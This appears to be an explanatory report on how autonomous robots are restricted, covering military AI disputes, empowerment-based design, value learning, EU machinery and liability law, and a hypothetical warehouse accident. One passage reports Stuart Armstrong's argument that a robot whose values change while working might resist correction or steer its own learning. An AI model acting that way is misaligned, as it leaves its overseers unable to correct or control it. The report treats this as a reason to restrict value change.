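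Google and OpenAI have loosened their restrictions on military AI. After employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington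 declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. It announced that its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published prohibited this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore narrow this restriction by rewriting its directive. Anthropic's refusal did not depend on the directive, but it bound only Anthropic, so the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

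## How much of the research is about restrictions, and what else researchers propose

Safety filters, permits, liability rules and weapons treaties all limit what robots do or what people may do with them. Several published counts show roughly whether researchers respond to autonomous robots mainly with technical and legal restrictions like these.

### What the counts show

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviews 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. The largest group concerns physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and limiting force. Ethical and social questions come second, and fewer studies deal with cybersecurity or with standards and regulation. The field is growing quickly, from 10 of the studies in 2021 to 50 in 2025.

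These figures suggest that technical restrictions get more attention than legal ones. But physical safety covers more than restrictions. For example, it includes a robot sensing that it is about to fall and choosing the least damaging way to land. The reviewers accepted only studies about safety, so their count cannot show what share of all robotics research deals with safety. They also left out unpublished work by companies.

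In robotics as a whole, safety and ethics are less prominent. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) counted keywords in 110,108 papers from AI, robotics and computer science. Ethical terms were much rarer than technical ones, and the gap looked even larger at robotics conferences. That count is old, and it would miss a paper that discussed limiting a robot's speed without using ethical terms. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) observed that robotics research often does not consider whether the robot's task is safe. According to the humanoid review, Arents and colleagues found in 2021 that more than half of studies of people and robots working together mentioned no particular safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures during their experiments.

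Researchers who build robots for vulnerable people often leave ethics out too. In *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a survey of research on robots for wellbeing, only 41% of the papers reviewed mentioned ethical implications. *ARC* (2026) cites an analysis of 20 European projects on elder-care robots, which found that the projects gave limited attention to ethical and legal questions. A lack of training may be part of the reason. Only 3 of the 21 doctoral students in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) had taken an ethics course or similar training, though 21 students are too few to represent the field.

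Some scholars complain that discussion of robots focuses on either law or technology alone and neglects how law and society affect each other. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the humanoid review, which found few studies connecting engineering with regulation.

Reviews of single topics show that each has a substantial literature, but their totals can't be combined to work out each topic's share of the research, because each review set its own search terms and dates. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found 181 papers on mathematical ways of specifying and checking what robots do. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) covers research on whether robots and other artificial beings deserve moral consideration, which has little to do with restricting robots. Scholars of philosophy or ethics contributed 28% of the items in that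 review, and legal scholars 17%.

Much writing on AI also recommends good conduct without restricting anyone. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a count of AI ethics documents in which 98% offered voluntary guidance and about 4.5% proposed stricter regulation. The shares total more than 100%, so some documents must have done both. The documents concern AI in general, but the British principles of robotics, which set no penalties, would also count as voluntary guidance.

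Asking researchers what they favour would give better evidence of their views than counting their papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers about trust and governance in September and October 2019, but only 17% of those it contacted responded. It contacted researchers with papers at two AI conferences, so the respondents do not represent roboticists. Their answers also predate robots that run on large language models.

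The claim is therefore about right for robot safety specialists, who work more on technical limits than on legal ones. However, many roboticists seem not to respond to the problem at all.

### The complaint that restrictions only forbid

Some researchers think restrictions are the wrong place to start. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, want a general principle for "what a robot should do in the first place". A robot could need such a principle when it meets a situation nobody planned for and has to set its own goal, or when it has several permitted ways to finish a job and needs a reason to prefer one.

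They are particularly critical of the "kill switch", because a robot sometimes has to act to keep people safe. *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay from the same research group, gives the example of a care robot that might need to catch an old person who falls.

Nallur points out that if a robot can satisfy a constraint that specifies only what must not happen, it is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. The designer does not have to know the best action in every situation, only which outcomes to rule out.

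The complaint is fair for a home robot with vague duties, but less so for a warehouse robot told to bring a shelf to a worker, because the task gives it its goal. Restrictive systems can also include duties to act. Nallur describes a robot that Shim and Arkin built to assist people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Its ethical governor had rules about both required and prohibited behaviour, and if a patient started yelling, the robot intervened in a way based on medical guidelines.

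### Robots that keep people's options open

Salge and Polani's alternative is to have the robot maximise "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will sense later. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in situation *r* is

*E(r) = max I(A; S′ | r)*

Here *A* is the agent's action, or a short series of actions, and *S′* is what it senses afterwards. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information *S′* provides about *A*. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

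If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a person on a tiled floor can stay put or step onto any of four neighbouring tiles. They have five possible results, or about 2.3 bits of empowerment. If a robot parks on one of those tiles, four results remain, or 2 bits. If the person is locked in a cupboard and cannot move, there is only one result and their empowerment is zero. The robot can calculate all this without knowing where the person wants to go.

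Salge and Polani use three versions, which correspond loosely to Asimov's laws:

- **Human empowerment**, for the first law. The robot acts to preserve or increase the person's options. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them pass.
- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment**, for the second law. This measures how far the person's actions affect what the robot senses. To increase it, the robot stays where the person can influence it and responds consistently, so the person could learn to direct it with gestures.
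- **Robot empowerment**, for the third law. A broken or trapped robot has few options, so the robot avoids damage and dead ends. In an experiment from 2013, a real robot that was following a person kept out of a narrow passage for this reason.

The three kinds of empowerment can conflict. In a computer game, a companion character that maximised its own empowerment would not follow the player into a narrow corridor until its developers added transfer empowerment. In another version, the companion avoided the player, who could shoot it, but became less inclined to flee when the developers had it assume that the player meant well.

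Applying empowerment to real robots is difficult. The robot has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do, and the computation grows rapidly with the number of possible actions and with how far ahead the robot looks. Looking only a few steps ahead takes less computation but can be dangerous. A toddler who can reach a medicine bottle has more options for the next few seconds than one who cannot, so a robot that looks only that far ahead might hand the bottle over. Salge and Polani acknowledge the problem of long-term harm and do not present empowerment as a complete ethics.

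Helping one person can also take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated five-by-five grids. An assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Some assistants learned to maximise a measure closely related to the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead. Others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted randomly.

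| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants obstructed the bystander without being programmed to. One stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant give equal weight to both people's empowerment. In the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's control, equal weighting increased that control 52% of the time and otherwise made no significant difference. The user achieved less as a result, and there is no formula for deciding how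 much weight each person should get.

In the last two rows of the table, assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 58% of layouts when they could not freeze people, and in 96% when they could. The layouts differed between rows, so the comparison is approximate, but a ban on restraining bystanders would probably prevent much of this harm. It would make little difference to the empowerment-maximising assistants, which had hardly any reason to freeze anyone.

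Empowerment looks more like a way to choose among permitted actions than a replacement for limits. Salge and Polani treat it as secondary to the robot's main job, and in several of their simulations the robot shuts down when it is within a certain distance of a person. In one, that shutdown gives the person influence over the robot, because they can stop it by walking up to it.

### Robots that learn values or virtues

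Another approach is to teach the robot to judge actions as a thoughtful person would. Nallur's survey describes GenEth, a system by Anderson and colleagues for care robots. Ethicists supply cases with the right answers, and the program infers a general principle to apply to new cases. The robot then ranks its available actions from best to worst, which gives it guidance on what to do that a list of prohibitions doesn't provide.

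An earlier program by the same group advised nurses on dilemmas such as what to do when a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. It recommended trying again to change the patient's mind, because the patient might not have foreseen the consequences. A nurse could ignore this advice, but a robot acting on its own conclusion could pressure the patient, so a hospital would still want a firm limit on what the robot may do after a refusal.

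Nallur also reports that researchers haven't agreed on which ethical theory to build in or how to test the result. Many test with invented dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A robot could give a defensible answer to that dilemma and still create an everyday hazard, such as leaving a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove.

A robot can also learn values through reinforcement learning, but the designer still has to define what earns a reward. Nallur cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that a robot whose values can change while it is working might resist correction or steer its own learning towards values that spare it hard choices. Preventing this requires restricting how the robot's values may change.

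Pagallo's *Even Angels Need the Rules* sets out the philosopher Keith Abney's case for virtue ethics, which judges an agent by its character and how well it fulfils its role instead of by its obedience to rules. Abney argues that the same act can be good or bad depending on the machine's purpose. Cutting into someone's chest, for example, is proper for a surgical robot but a terrible malfunction in a robotic bandsaw. He also argues that virtue ethics suits learning machines because it lets a robot gradually work out what good behaviour is in its role.

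A surgical robot cannot learn by making mistakes on patients, so it would need to learn in a simulator or with a shield that blocks dangerous actions. Abney also accepts that virtue has limits. As the group of people dealing with robots becomes larger and more varied, shared values and social disapproval prevent fewer problems, and society needs rules about rights and duties.

### Why morally perfect robots would need legal rules

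The legal scholar Pagallo argues that even if everyone agreed on what is right and robots always acted accordingly, these "angelic" robots would still need rules to coordinate with each other. For example, two delivery robots that try to make way for each other in a corridor may both move to the same side, so they need a convention about which side to take. They would also need what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which determine how a community makes and changes its other rules.

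Even a robot that always behaves ethically could drop a heavy box on someone's foot if a part broke, so rules are still needed to decide who pays for the injury. In criminal law, courts may punish only what a law already defines as a crime. If robots make a new kind of wrongdoing possible, a legislature has to make it a crime first, even if people agree that it is wrong.

This is a strong argument against substituting ethics for law, but it does not show that every legal restriction is useful. Pagallo himself worries that strict liability can discourage people from testing robots. Without tests, insurers and lawmakers lack the accident data they need to set premiums and write better rules. He recommends special zones like those in Japan, which opened the first in Fukuoka in 2003. Inside them, authorities relax some rules so that researchers can test robots among ordinary people. These zones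 still require law, since someone has to define them and decide which rules to suspend.

### Designing the surroundings around people

Designers can also change the robot's workplace or how it communicates with the people there. The humanoid review cites an experiment by Bhattathiri and colleagues in a warehouse setting, in which a mobile robot clearly signalled its next movements, such as an upcoming turn. Productivity improved, as did the trust and comfort of the people working alongside the robot. A separation monitor would only have slowed the robot when people came close.

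Signals work only if somebody notices them, so the robot must still be able to stop for a worker who is looking the other way. Changing the building can be more dependable. If a family keeps medicine in a locked cabinet that the robot cannot open, the robot cannot leave the medicine within a baby's reach, even if it fails to recognise the bottle or the baby. The lock restricts the robot physically instead of through software. This approach suits hazards that people can lock away or separate from the robot, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them.

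Consulting the people who will live with robots may also lead to restrictions. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) describes community discussions about robots meant to support wellbeing. Participants called for tests on a diverse range of people and for safety requirements built into the robot. They also changed what the restrictions should protect by raising emotional safety, especially for children, which the international standard for personal care robots does not appear to cover.

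### Leaving the task to people

The most cautious option is not to use a robot for certain tasks. A care home might let a robot deliver laundry but leave bathing and feeding to human staff. For those tasks, this avoids failures of sensors, filters and learned values, and nobody has to prove anything about the software.

Declining to build or use a robot is an alternative to restriction when it is voluntary, but it binds only those who choose it, such as the researchers who pledged not to work on autonomous weapons. The law can also lead others to decline. Pagallo notes that strict liability leads people to cut back on risky activities, and that the precautionary principle, which favours preventing an activity when its dangers are uncertain, can stop them altogether. But a law that forbids using a robot for a task is itself a restriction, and the strictest kind.

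Declining to use a robot also has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because nobody records the accidents the robot would have prevented. If the care home has too few staff at night, a resident who falls may lie on the floor until morning. Declining is therefore easiest to justify where people are available to do the work well, or where the robot's mistakes would be much worse than theirs.

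## Scope and enforceability compared

Anyone who gives a task to a robot will usually depend on several restrictions at once. The table compares the main ones. "Before", "during" and "after" are relative to the moment of harm.

| Restriction | What it covers | What or whom it binds | When it acts | Who detects a breach | Sanction | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules in the planner | Actions and places an engineer can define exactly | The robot | Before | The planner | None; the planner drops the action | The robot misjudges where things are |
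| Robot constitution | Any danger that words can describe | The robot | Before | A language model | None; the robot refuses | The model misjudges the scene |
| Limits on speed, force and distance | Moving parts near people | The robot and the company that installs it | Before; force limits also during | Sensors, and the installer's measurements | None; the robot slows or stops | A sensor misses a person |
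| Safety filter | Commands that would break a measurable margin | The main controller | Before | The filter | None; the filter changes the command | A wrong prediction, or no safe command left |
| Stop controls | All movement | The robot | Before or during | Whoever sees the danger | None; the robot stops | Nobody presses in time, or stopping is itself dangerous |
| Limits on learning after sale | Changes to the trained model | The manufacturer | Before | An assessor or regulator | Loss of approval | Tests miss a new fault, or an old one stays |
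| EU approval before sale | Most machinery | The manufacturer and importer | Before; recalls after | Usually the manufacturer, later the authorities | Recall and national penalties | The manufacturer assesses itself badly and nobody inspects |
| Operating permits | Driverless cars on named roads or in set conditions | The manufacturer or operator | Before; suspension after | Officials and police, often from company data | Suspension and fines | The company withholds data |
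| Drone identification | Most registered drones in the US | The pilot and manufacturer | During flight | Police with a receiver | Penalties for the pilot | Nobody is listening |
| US import block | New foreign-made mobile robots | The manufacturer and seller | Before | The FCC | No lawful sale | Robots already in use stay in use |
| Product liability | Injuries and some other losses from defects | The manufacturer, importer and others | After | The injured person | Compensation | Lack of proof, or a bankrupt company |
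| Proposed weapons treaty | Autonomous weapons | States | Before and after | Other states and investigators | Mainly political | Rivals stay out, or hide what their software does |

Built-in limits carry no penalty of their own, and manufacturers can remove them unless a law requires them. DJI, for example, removed its automatic no-fly blocks.

### A warehouse accident in 2027

Suppose a German warehouse buys a humanoid robot in March 2027. A trained model controls its arms, which move at up to 1 m/s. A conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes within 1.09 m, the separation distance the manufacturer calculated for that speed. In September the manufacturer sends an update with a new model that moves the arms at 2 m/s, and nobody changes the scanner's setting. The arms now take 0.6 s to brake instead of 0.3 s, so the required distance is 2.12 m. A worker walks up to the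 robot, the scanner triggers the stop about a metre too late, and a box in the robot's hands breaks her wrist.

The surest protection would have been a speed limit in a safety controller that the update could not change. The arms would then have kept to 1 m/s even if the new model had commanded 2 m/s. A safety filter that calculated the braking distance from the arms' actual speed could also have slowed them in time. Testing each new version's stopping distance before release could have offered protection too, and a plan for changes after sale can require such tests.

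The emergency stop would have helped only if someone had seen the danger and pressed the button within a fraction of a second. A robot constitution would probably not have helped, because turning round with a box is harmless and only the speed was dangerous.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), might have prevented the accident by requiring the manufacturer to plan for it. Protective measures must aim to remove risks throughout a machine's foreseeable lifetime, which includes digital modifications the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer that was already planning faster models in March should therefore have assessed them then.

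If the manufacturer had no such plan, the update might count as a "substantial modification", and whoever made it would have to assess the machine again. To count, a change must increase a risk and also require either new measures for stability or strength, or extra protective devices that in turn require changes to the safety control system. The manufacturer could argue that enlarging the zone of an existing scanner adds no device. A modification that the manufacturer planned never counts as substantial, however large it is.

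After the accident, the manufacturer must correct the fault immediately, perhaps by restoring the old model, and inform the national authorities. If the manufacturer does not act, the authorities can order a recall. These duties protect workers only from later accidents.

For the injured worker, the law can only decide who pays. The revised Product Liability Directive applies because the robot went on sale after 8 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer liable for a defective update it supplied, even if the robot was safe in March. The warehouse's failure to enlarge the zone does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, although her own carelessness could. If an accident insurer has already paid her, it can take over her claim.

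Some of her evidence may be gone before her right to sue expires. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If the robot counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation requires its software-based safety systems to keep data on their decisions, but only for a year. The log of interventions in the software is kept for five years, so it should still show when the new model arrived. It might not show what the robot measured as she approached, so it would help her lawyer to ask for that data early.

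The remaining restrictions do not apply to this robot. It needs no driving permit, it is not a weapon, and the American import block has no force in Germany. The AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery, and the European Union does not require compliance with their replacements until August 2028. Even then, the new rules would probably not cover this robot, because its safety functions are conventional.

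If the warehouse had bought the robot before 20 January 2027, the older machinery directive would have governed its design, but the authorities could still have used the new Regulation's powers to withdraw it.

### Early limits and late duties

A speed limit in the safety controller takes effect within a fraction of a second, without anyone having to prove a violation. But it covers only speed, so a robot moving within the limit could still hand a worker a leaking bottle of acid. Product liability covers any defect that injures somebody, including kinds that nobody had anticipated, but it applies only after the injury and requires evidence. It can also take years. In 2025, a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash that happened in 2019.

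In theory, duties that apply after an accident also help prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them takes more care. The evidence for this is thin. Leenes and colleagues report that researchers have found no measurable effect of product liability on product safety in the United States, perhaps because companies already have their reputations to protect. They also cite a study of American aviation, an industry that lawsuits had nearly destroyed. After Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994, accidents fell because aircraft users invested more in safety.

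Aircraft also have to pass official certification, so liability may have added little to their safety. Most robots in Europe are sold on the manufacturer's own declaration that they meet the rules, so the threat of a lawsuit may matter more for them.

Unlike most legal restrictions, import blocks take effect before the first customer receives a robot, because officials can check where a machine comes from without watching it work. But because they depend only on origin, they do not stop dangerous machines made in America.

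Rules written in ordinary language are built into the robot and apply before it moves, but they can also cover dangers that are hard to measure, such as medicine within a baby's reach. They are less reliable, however. With the best set of rules, or "constitution", that Google DeepMind tested, human raters disagreed with about one in six of the model's verdicts, averaged over normal conditions and a test that imitated a corrupted model.

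The important difference between rules therefore seems to be how much judgment they require, not whether they are technical or legal. An engineer or an official can apply a rule early if it depends on something easy to check, such as a speed or a country of manufacture. If it depends on whether something is dangerous or defective, they have to wait for evidence or trust a model that may be wrong.

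### Definitions that cover too much or too little

A rule about robots also needs to define which machines it covers. The broad definition that Leenes and colleagues suggest includes dishwashers and traffic lights, because both run a program. Under that definition, a law that required every robot to have an event log and a registered owner would apply to millions of household dishwashers.

The Machinery Regulation defines its scope without using the word "robot". It covers, roughly, any powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, put together for a specific application. This definition also fits dishwashers, so the European Union added an exception for household appliances that the rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover. The regulation also excludes weapons, machines specially designed for the military or police, and research machines for temporary use in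 laboratories.

A broad definition with a list of exceptions works well for new designs, because the law covers an unfamiliar machine until legislators exempt it. But each exception creates another boundary that manufacturers can dispute. The manufacturer of a humanoid that only does housework, for example, could argue that the robot is a household appliance to try to avoid the requirements for machines that learn.

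Broad categories can also hide important differences. When Leenes and colleagues wrote in 2017, EU law treated the da Vinci surgical robot as a medical device, like scissors and scalpels. The rules covered the device's design and set no specific qualifications for surgeons who used it. Yet a surgeon has to learn to work from three-dimensional images and control arms that move in seven ways. Some American patients sued the manufacturer for training surgeons too little, although in one 2013 case a jury found that it had prepared the surgeon adequately.

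Companies and users can escape a narrowly defined rule by changing the machine. Interconnects describes police who tethered a drone to avoid the regulations for free-flying ones. The American import block covers robots above 2 kg, so a manufacturer of small robots might avoid it by using a lighter battery. A robot can also fall outside a rule without anyone intending it, as when state laws written for wheeled delivery robots did not cover the four-legged Spot.

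People also mean different things by "autonomous", so adding the word does not solve the problem. In *The Politics of Robot Autonomy*, Burri (2017) contrasts a technical meaning, about what programmers can achieve now, with a philosophical one, about what robots may become. He observed both in 2015, at a robot competition in California and in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. At the competition, operators gave a robot called CHIMP general instructions, and it planned its own limb movements. Its team called this autonomy, but a diplomat might reply that a human was still choosing what the robot did.

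Burri also cites the legal scholar Curtis Karnow, who counts a robot as autonomous only if it learns on its own. If a statute used that definition, a manufacturer might avoid the rules by freezing the model before sale, even if the model's behaviour remained just as hard to predict.

### Four dilemmas for regulators

Definitions are part of a wider difficulty in keeping up with technology, one of four dilemmas that Leenes and colleagues describe. A law that concentrates on harmful effects without naming any technology lasts longer, but people find it harder to know what it requires. For example, a technician knows exactly what to set when the limit is 250 mm per second, but that limit may become outdated, while "Do not endanger anyone" will still make sense after today's robots are obsolete.

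Regulators also have to protect people without stifling useful inventions. Leenes and colleagues suggest that separating safety from compensation may help. With high technical standards, manufacturers would know in advance how much to invest in safety, and a separate scheme, such as insurance, would pay victims. They consider exempting makers of robotic prostheses from liability on this basis. But a manufacturer with no liability has little financial reason to add a useful sensor that the standard doesn't mention.

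Another dilemma is whether to follow people's values or try to change them. A government may want driverless cars because they could reduce accidents, while many drivers enjoy the freedom of driving themselves. For blind people, the same cars offer a freedom they never had. Similarly, a care robot that watches an elderly person all day may give them the confidence to go out, but it could also lock the door to keep them safe. Leenes and colleagues recommend finding out which values are at stake in each setting before writing the rules.

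The main dilemma for built-in limits is between effectiveness and legitimacy. A software limit is effective because people cannot simply break it and argue about it in court afterwards. Its legitimacy depends on who chose it, whether the people affected can find out what it is, and whether it leaves them enough freedom.

Private committees write many of the detailed limits, including how hard a robot may press on someone's hand. Technical standards keep up with new machines better than legislation does, but Leenes and colleagues warn that setting limits this way may favour private interests and weaken democratic control. The European Commission assesses harmonised standards before manufacturers get any legal benefit from following them, which gives the public some protection, though few people outside industry will read the standards.

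The legal scholar Roger Brownsword, whom Leenes and colleagues cite, raises the deeper objection that people need the chance to do the right thing for the right reasons, which a machine takes away by making wrongdoing impossible. For example, a metro passenger facing a turnstile as tall as a person cannot choose to be honest. People may also forget that a built-in limit was once a rule and stop asking whether the rule is good.

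This objection has little force against a speed limit that protects warehouse workers, since having the option to injure a colleague doesn't improve anyone's character. It is stronger against a care robot that decides when its owner should go to bed. An override can restore some freedom, but it makes the limit less effective. The man with dementia who could turn his cooker back on was mainly risking his own safety in his own home, whereas a drone pilot who dismisses a warning near an airport risks other people's lives. Overrides seem reasonable mainly when, as in the man's case, the user bears most of the risk.

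Some laws also lose part of their meaning when engineers turn them into code. A robot can automatically blur faces and delete recordings after use. But EU data protection law may require consent before a care robot makes certain decisions, and it is unclear whether a patient must agree to every important decision or only once, at setup. Visitors may have to agree too. Legislators left terms like consent open so that courts could adapt them, and a programmer who picks one answer removes that flexibility.

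Leenes and colleagues still think that robots will need some built-in law. They reject the European Parliament's remark that nobody can convert Asimov's laws into code, if Parliament meant that to apply to laws in general. A driverless car, for example, must be able to switch between countries' traffic rules, because one that could only drive on the right would be useless in Britain.

### Acting too early or too late

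Timing is a further problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Lawmakers who act early do not know what a technology will do. If they wait until they know, people may depend on it so much that changing it is expensive, drastic or impossible.

The state laws that did not cover Spot came too early. Interconnects cites the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft as an example of law that came too late. They grew in California while their legal position was doubtful, and a ballot measure, Proposition 22, later made it legal. The American block on foreign robots also came too late for the machines already in use, which the FCC left in service.

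Leenes and colleagues add that strict early rules can backfire. If one country makes development too expensive, companies elsewhere may build the product to their own standards and later sell it in that country. This is less of a risk for a large market that applies its rules to imports. A Chinese or American company that wants to sell humanoid robots in the EU must comply with the Machinery Regulation wherever it develops them.

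Software updates ease the dilemma in one respect, because a regulator can demand a change to robots already in use. Cruise corrected the software in 950 cars after its accident in San Francisco. But an update cannot add a missing laser scanner or make a robot's arm lighter, so regulators still need to set hardware rules early.

Leenes and colleagues discuss one remedy, responsible research and innovation, in which developers and the public consider a product's ethical and social effects while it is still being developed. This may reveal problems sooner, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company that ignores them.

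A law that officials can adjust is a more forceful remedy. The European Commission can change the list of machines that need stricter assessment without a new law. Member states must supply data on accidents and defects every five years. That is slow for humanoids, which can change a great deal in that time, but a member state can raise a concern at any point, and the Commission must then assess it.

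The Commission can also require outside assessment without a record of accidents if a category of machine poses a serious potential risk and the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. Humanoids may qualify, since Ding and colleagues found no established method for calculating how often a walking robot will fail to stop safely. This power is probably the most practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma in current machinery law, if the Commission uses it.

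### What combining restrictions gains

No restriction in the table covers everything, so regulators and manufacturers combine them. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous approach in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same approach only once in 10,000. But if half of each safeguard's failures happen because dust covers a scanner that both use, both will fail together about once in 200, which is 50 times as often. An engineer who tests each safeguard alone won't detect this difference, because each still misses one approach in 100.

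The warehouse robot could have had this weakness even with more safeguards. A distance monitor, a safety filter and a planner rule about people would all have failed if they had relied on the same blocked scanner. An update can create the same problem by changing the trained model and the filter together. Separate sensors help, as does running the safety controller on its own computer, where updates to the trained model cannot alter it.

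Legal duties can also reinforce each other. A breach of the Machinery Regulation can give an injured worker a presumption of defect in her liability claim, and the court must also take any recall into account. But one law can weaken another. The Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement. If a badly written law required robots to freeze in every emergency, and a frozen robot trapped someone's hand, the victim might lose the claim because the manufacturer had obeyed the law.

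Several legal duties can also depend on evidence from a single source, the manufacturer, which writes the risk assessment, declares that the robot complies and usually controls the technical data. An inspector, an insurer and a court may therefore all rely on the same incomplete file. The court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, but this helps less if nobody knows the evidence exists. California's regulators needed Cruise's own video to see that its car had dragged a woman along the street.

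An outside copy of the records would make them harder to alter. The proposal for verifying attacks by autonomous weapons has an outside agency hold a short code computed from each record, and this could also work for warehouse robots. For events the robot never recorded, investigators would still need a separate source, such as a warehouse camera or a colleague who saw what happened.
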